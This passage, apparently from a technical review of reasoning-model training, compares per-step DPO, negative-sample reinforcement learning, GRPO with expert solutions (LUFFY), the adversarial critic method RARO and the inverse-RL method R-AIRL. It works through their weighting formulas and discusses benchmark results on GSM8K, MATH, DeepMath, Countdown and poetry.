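They report that per-step DPO performed as well as SFT on eight times as much data. The factor is so large because adding data reduces errors slowly. By their scaling laws, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, so a MATH error rate of 60% would fall to 54%. The model's correct solutions account for a factor of two, which leaves a factor of four for the failures and the search for the faulty step. The comparison also covers only the amount of data, not the large amount of computation needed to sample continuations from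 every step.

### Learning from wrong answers alone

Reinforcement learning with a verifier raises the probability of correct samples and lowers that of incorrect ones. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) studies these effects separately. Training language models only to avoid their wrong answers on math problems improved their accuracy on a single attempt and their chance of at least one success in many attempts, up to 256. The results often matched those of standard reinforcement learning, which uses both kinds of sample. Training only on correct samples also improved accuracy on a single attempt, but it lowered the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

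With unlimited fresh samples, the two halves would give the same average update, because the gradients of a model's own samples average to zero. They differ because training uses only a few samples at a time. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A and B, and one wrong solution, C, each with its own adjustable score. The table shows the probabilities after one update of size 1.

| Update | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
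|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Sample A and raise it | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Sample C and lower it | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Suppose a model is equally likely to produce two correct solutions, A and B, and sometimes produces a wrong one, C. Raising the probability of A lowers the probability of both B and C. The model then samples A more often and training raises its probability again, so the model can settle on whichever correct solution it sampled first. Lowering the probability of C leaves A and B equally likely. Once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, training on wrong answers no longer changes the model, while training on correct answers keeps concentrating the policy.

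Losing variety does little harm when a model gets one attempt, but more when it gets several. A model that solves each of two problems half the time averages 50% with one attempt and 99.6% with eight. A model that always solves the first problem but solves the second only 20% of the time averages 60% with one attempt and 92% with eight. Success within 256 attempts is still a rather generous measure, because a user needs some way to recognise the correct answer.

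Lowering the probability of wrong answers works only if the model already gives the correct answer some probability. The freed probability moves to other outputs that are already likely under the model, which may include another wrong answer. Drawing new samples from the updated model partly protects against this, because they will include the new mistake and training can then lower its probability too.

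A model that rarely fails soon has few negatives to learn from. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) proposes using reinforcement learning to train a separate model to write wrong solutions whose reasoning looks plausible. This is partly motivated by Hamdan and Yuret's finding that models learn more from near misses than from random errors. However, the generated errors may differ from those the model in training would make. The same paper cites a 2026 result by Tian and colleagues that plain SFT on wrong solutions can improve performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Setlur and colleagues expected such training to make the model err more. The two views are compatible if the wrong solutions consist mostly of correct steps.

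### Expert solutions among the model's own attempts

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning, samples a group of solutions to each problem. It gives solution $i$, with reward $R_i$, the weight

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)},$$

and raises or lowers its probability accordingly. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and all the weights are zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems it can't yet solve.

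LUFFY, the method of *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), adds solutions from a stronger model, such as DeepSeek-R1, to the group. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which reproduces LUFFY as a baseline, uses one expert solution and seven of the model's own attempts per problem. If a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the weights are:

| Model's attempts that are correct | Expert solution | Each correct attempt | Each failed attempt |
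|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | +2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| 3 of 7 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 of 7 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 7 of 7 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the first row, one of the eight rewards is 1, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The expert solution gets a weight of $0.875/0.33 = 2.65$ and each failure gets $-0.125/0.33 = -0.38$. Failures get negative weight because they score below the group's average. A correct attempt by the model gets the same weight as the expert's solution, whereas SPIN would have lowered the attempt's probability.

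The failures in the first row contribute less than you would expect from their weights. If the model never solves a problem, all of its samples are failures, so their gradients cancel on average. The expert solution then determines the direction of the update, and LUFFY comes close to imitation on the hardest problems. The failures matter more in the middle rows, where the model sometimes succeeds.

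Expert solutions often contain tokens that the model being trained would almost never write. Importance sampling, the usual correction for training on another model's text, scales each token's update by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. LUFFY leaves out the expert's probabilities, partly because the two models may split text into tokens differently. The scaling factor is then just $u$, the probability that the model being trained gives to the token, so a token with $u = 0.01$ would hardly affect the update.

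LUFFY therefore applies a shaping function, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives as $f(u) = u/(u + 0.1)$, where $u$ is the token's probability. With this function, the gradient of the token's log-probability is scaled by a factor proportional to $0.1u/(u+0.1)^2$ instead of $u$. This raises the factor from 0.01 to 0.083 for a token with probability 0.01, and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.09 for a token with probability 0.9. Training then concentrates on steps that the model was unlikely to take by itself. SFT gives every token a factor of 1.

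*Reuse your FLOPs* instead gives the model the opening of a solution from elsewhere and trains it on what it writes next. If the opening gets the model past the hardest part of the problem, some continuations will succeed and others will fail. The model can then learn from its own failures again, without having to imitate improbable text.

### A critic in place of the verifier

No program can check whether an essay or a poem is good, but there are plenty of good examples of both. For such tasks, *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) proposes relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation (RARO), which learns from questions and expert answers without the experts' reasoning.

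The missing reasoning gives IRL a practical advantage over SFT. A model that reasons before answering can reach the same answer $a$ to a question $q$ through many different chains of reasoning $z$, so the probability of the expert's answer is

$$\pi_\theta(a|q) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z, a|q).$$

Nobody can compute this sum, so ordinary SFT trains the model to give the answer directly. IRL has the same ideal solution as maximum likelihood but needs only samples, in which the model generates its own reasoning.

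RARO uses one network as both the policy and the critic, and it trains both with GRPO:

1. The policy reasons about each question and writes several answers.
2. The critic sees one of these answers beside the expert's, without labels. It reasons about them and either picks the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and 0.6 for a tie.
4. The critic earns 1 for finding the expert's answer, and 0.55 for a tie in the mathematics experiments.

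With the tie reward, the critic maximizes its expected reward by declaring a tie unless its confidence in one answer exceeds 55%. When the two answers are equally good, the policy then receives a constant reward of 0.6 instead of a random one. Half of the critic's training pairs come from a store of earlier answers, which prevents the policy from repeatedly returning to old exploits that the critic no longer detects.

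Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models using Countdown, DeepMath and a poetry task. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, for example 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). DeepMath contains harder mathematics problems. In the poetry task, the expert answers are published poems, and GPT-5 judged how often the model's poem was better than the published one.

| Task and model size | Start | SFT | Iterative DPO | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
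|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 33.0% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 34.2% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

RARO achieved 94% of the improvement from using a verifier on Countdown and 55% to 60% on DeepMath. This difference makes sense because a learned critic can replace a verifier only to the extent that it can judge the answers. A critic can check a Countdown answer with simple arithmetic, but it often has to solve a DeepMath problem to know which answer is right.

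The iterative DPO baseline closely resembles SPIN. On DeepMath it did worse than SFT at every model size, and at 3 and 7 billion parameters it did worse than no training. Its results were also erratic. On the poetry task at 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-5 gave its poems an average score of 48.6 out of 100 after the first round, 10.3 after the second and 29.3 after the third.

The SFT baseline on DeepMath is weak because Cai and colleagues discarded the dataset's worked solutions and kept only the final answers. SFT on bare answers discourages reasoning, and on Countdown its accuracy stayed at 40.7% however many tokens the model could use. RARO's accuracy there rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. RARO thus beats SFT when the expert reasoning is missing, but these experiments don't show whether it beats SFT on full solutions. A fairer comparison is with a method that rewards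 reasoning for making the expert's answer more probable. RARO scored 3.6, 6.0 and 8.2 points higher than this method on DeepMath as model size increased, and the margins were much larger on Countdown and poetry.

Using only final answers also makes DeepMath a weaker test of learning without a verifier than it appears. If the policy's answer is correct, it usually matches the expert's, and the critic has no basis for choosing between them. A tie can therefore work much like a check against a reference answer. But the critic in the 1.5-billion-parameter run declared a tie about 70% of the time, while the policy's test accuracy was 41%. It probably accepted many wrong answers as ties, each of which gave the policy a reward of 0.6.

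Poetry is a better test of the intended use, and a win rate of 25.0% against 5.9% for SFT is a large difference on 256 poems. The model still lost three quarters of the comparisons. GPT-5 also wrote the prompts it later used to judge the poems, so confirmation by human readers would be useful.

RARO's training was fragile in several ways. Without reasoning, the critic output a tie every time and the policy stopped learning. Without the store of earlier answers, the critic's reward oscillated and then collapsed. Removing either one lowered DeepMath accuracy by 5 to 6 points at 1.5 billion parameters. Using two separate networks lowered it by only 1.9 points, which is about the bootstrap error of a single score. Rewards kept oscillating in the poetry task even with the full method. RARO also needs more training steps than reinforcement learning with a verifier, and each step takes 15% to 32%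 longer. On Countdown, the 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller one, but this also happened with a verifier.

### Rewards learned from worked solutions

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do use the expert's reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a critic to score the tokens of a solution and then trains the policy with GRPO on those scores. The critic's examples are:

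- positive: expert solutions, and the model's own solutions whose final answer agrees with the expert's;
- negative: the model's own solutions whose final answer disagrees, and expert solutions with deliberate errors inserted.

Both authors' writing therefore appears on both sides, so the critic can't tell the sides apart by style alone. After 250 warm-up steps, training alternates three critic updates with one policy update for 400 rounds.

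Fanconi and colleagues compared three versions of the critic: one scores every token, one scores every fifteenth token, and one scores only the last token. Scoring only the last token generally worked best, so the table uses that version. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and MedReason, a set of medical exam questions. The last column shows results for reinforcement learning with a reward based on whether the final answer was correct.

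| Dataset | Model | SFT | R-AIRL, last token | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
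| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine settings, but only the three gains on GSM8K are clearly larger than the sampling error. Those gains may partly reflect damage done by SFT. The models were already instruction-tuned, and imitating GSM8K's short human-written solutions could have made them worse at arithmetic. The table doesn't include the models' scores before SFT or R-AIRL, which would show whether this happened.

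The method compares the model's final answer with the expert's, which is what a verifier does on GSM8K, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as free of verifiers. In their ablation with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy was 31% when the critic learned only to separate expert solutions from the model's, and 56% when it used answer agreement. The learned reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. A developer who can make this comparison could also use it directly as the reward, which did better in all nine settings.

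The critic that scored every token was the least stable. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the policy trained with it scored 38.4%, far below SFT. Dense scores should in principle help identify the faulty step, as in the work of Setlur and colleagues, but R-AIRL averages them over each solution and gives every token the same weight in the policy update. The policy therefore gets the noise of token-level judgements without learning which step was wrong.

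The reward is more useful when no reference answer is available. Choosing the solution with the highest reward out of 16 was more accurate than choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings, usually by a few points. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the policy whose accuracy had fallen to 38.4%, but that policy was still less accurate than SFT.

The critics could also locate errors. When the researchers changed an operator or a number in a correct GSM8K solution, the sharpest drop in the Llama critic's score fell within seven tokens of the change up to 86% of the time, compared with about 56% by chance. However, the critics had trained on solutions with the same kinds of inserted errors, so they may be worse at finding natural mistakes.

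### Which ingredient deserves the credit

The verifier contributes the most to the gains in mathematics. Contrasting expert answers with unchecked samples made the larger DeepMath models worse, and checking final answers raised R-AIRL's accuracy by 25 points. A learned critic can provide part of this benefit, and more of it when answers are easy to check.

Training on failed attempts helps beyond training on correct solutions alone, but mostly on problems the model can already solve some of the time. The clearest evidence is that incorrect solutions added 7.9 points on GSM8K, although Pang and colleagues also needed the likelihood term to get that gain. Failures helped much less on MATH, where the model rarely succeeded. Setlur and colleagues' fourfold gain in data efficiency came from the combination of the failures, the verifier that identified them and the extra sampling that located the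 faulty step.

Expert solutions should matter most on problems the model never solves, where its own samples give no direction for improvement. LUFFY is designed for that case. Elsewhere, the expert's reasoning contributed surprisingly little. The gains on ARC-Challenge and DeepMath required only correct final answers, and on GSM8K, training on the model's own correct solutions worked about as well as training on human-written ones. Poetry has no final answer to extract, so RARO's improvement on it is the best evidence in these experiments that expert examples can improve a model without a verifier.
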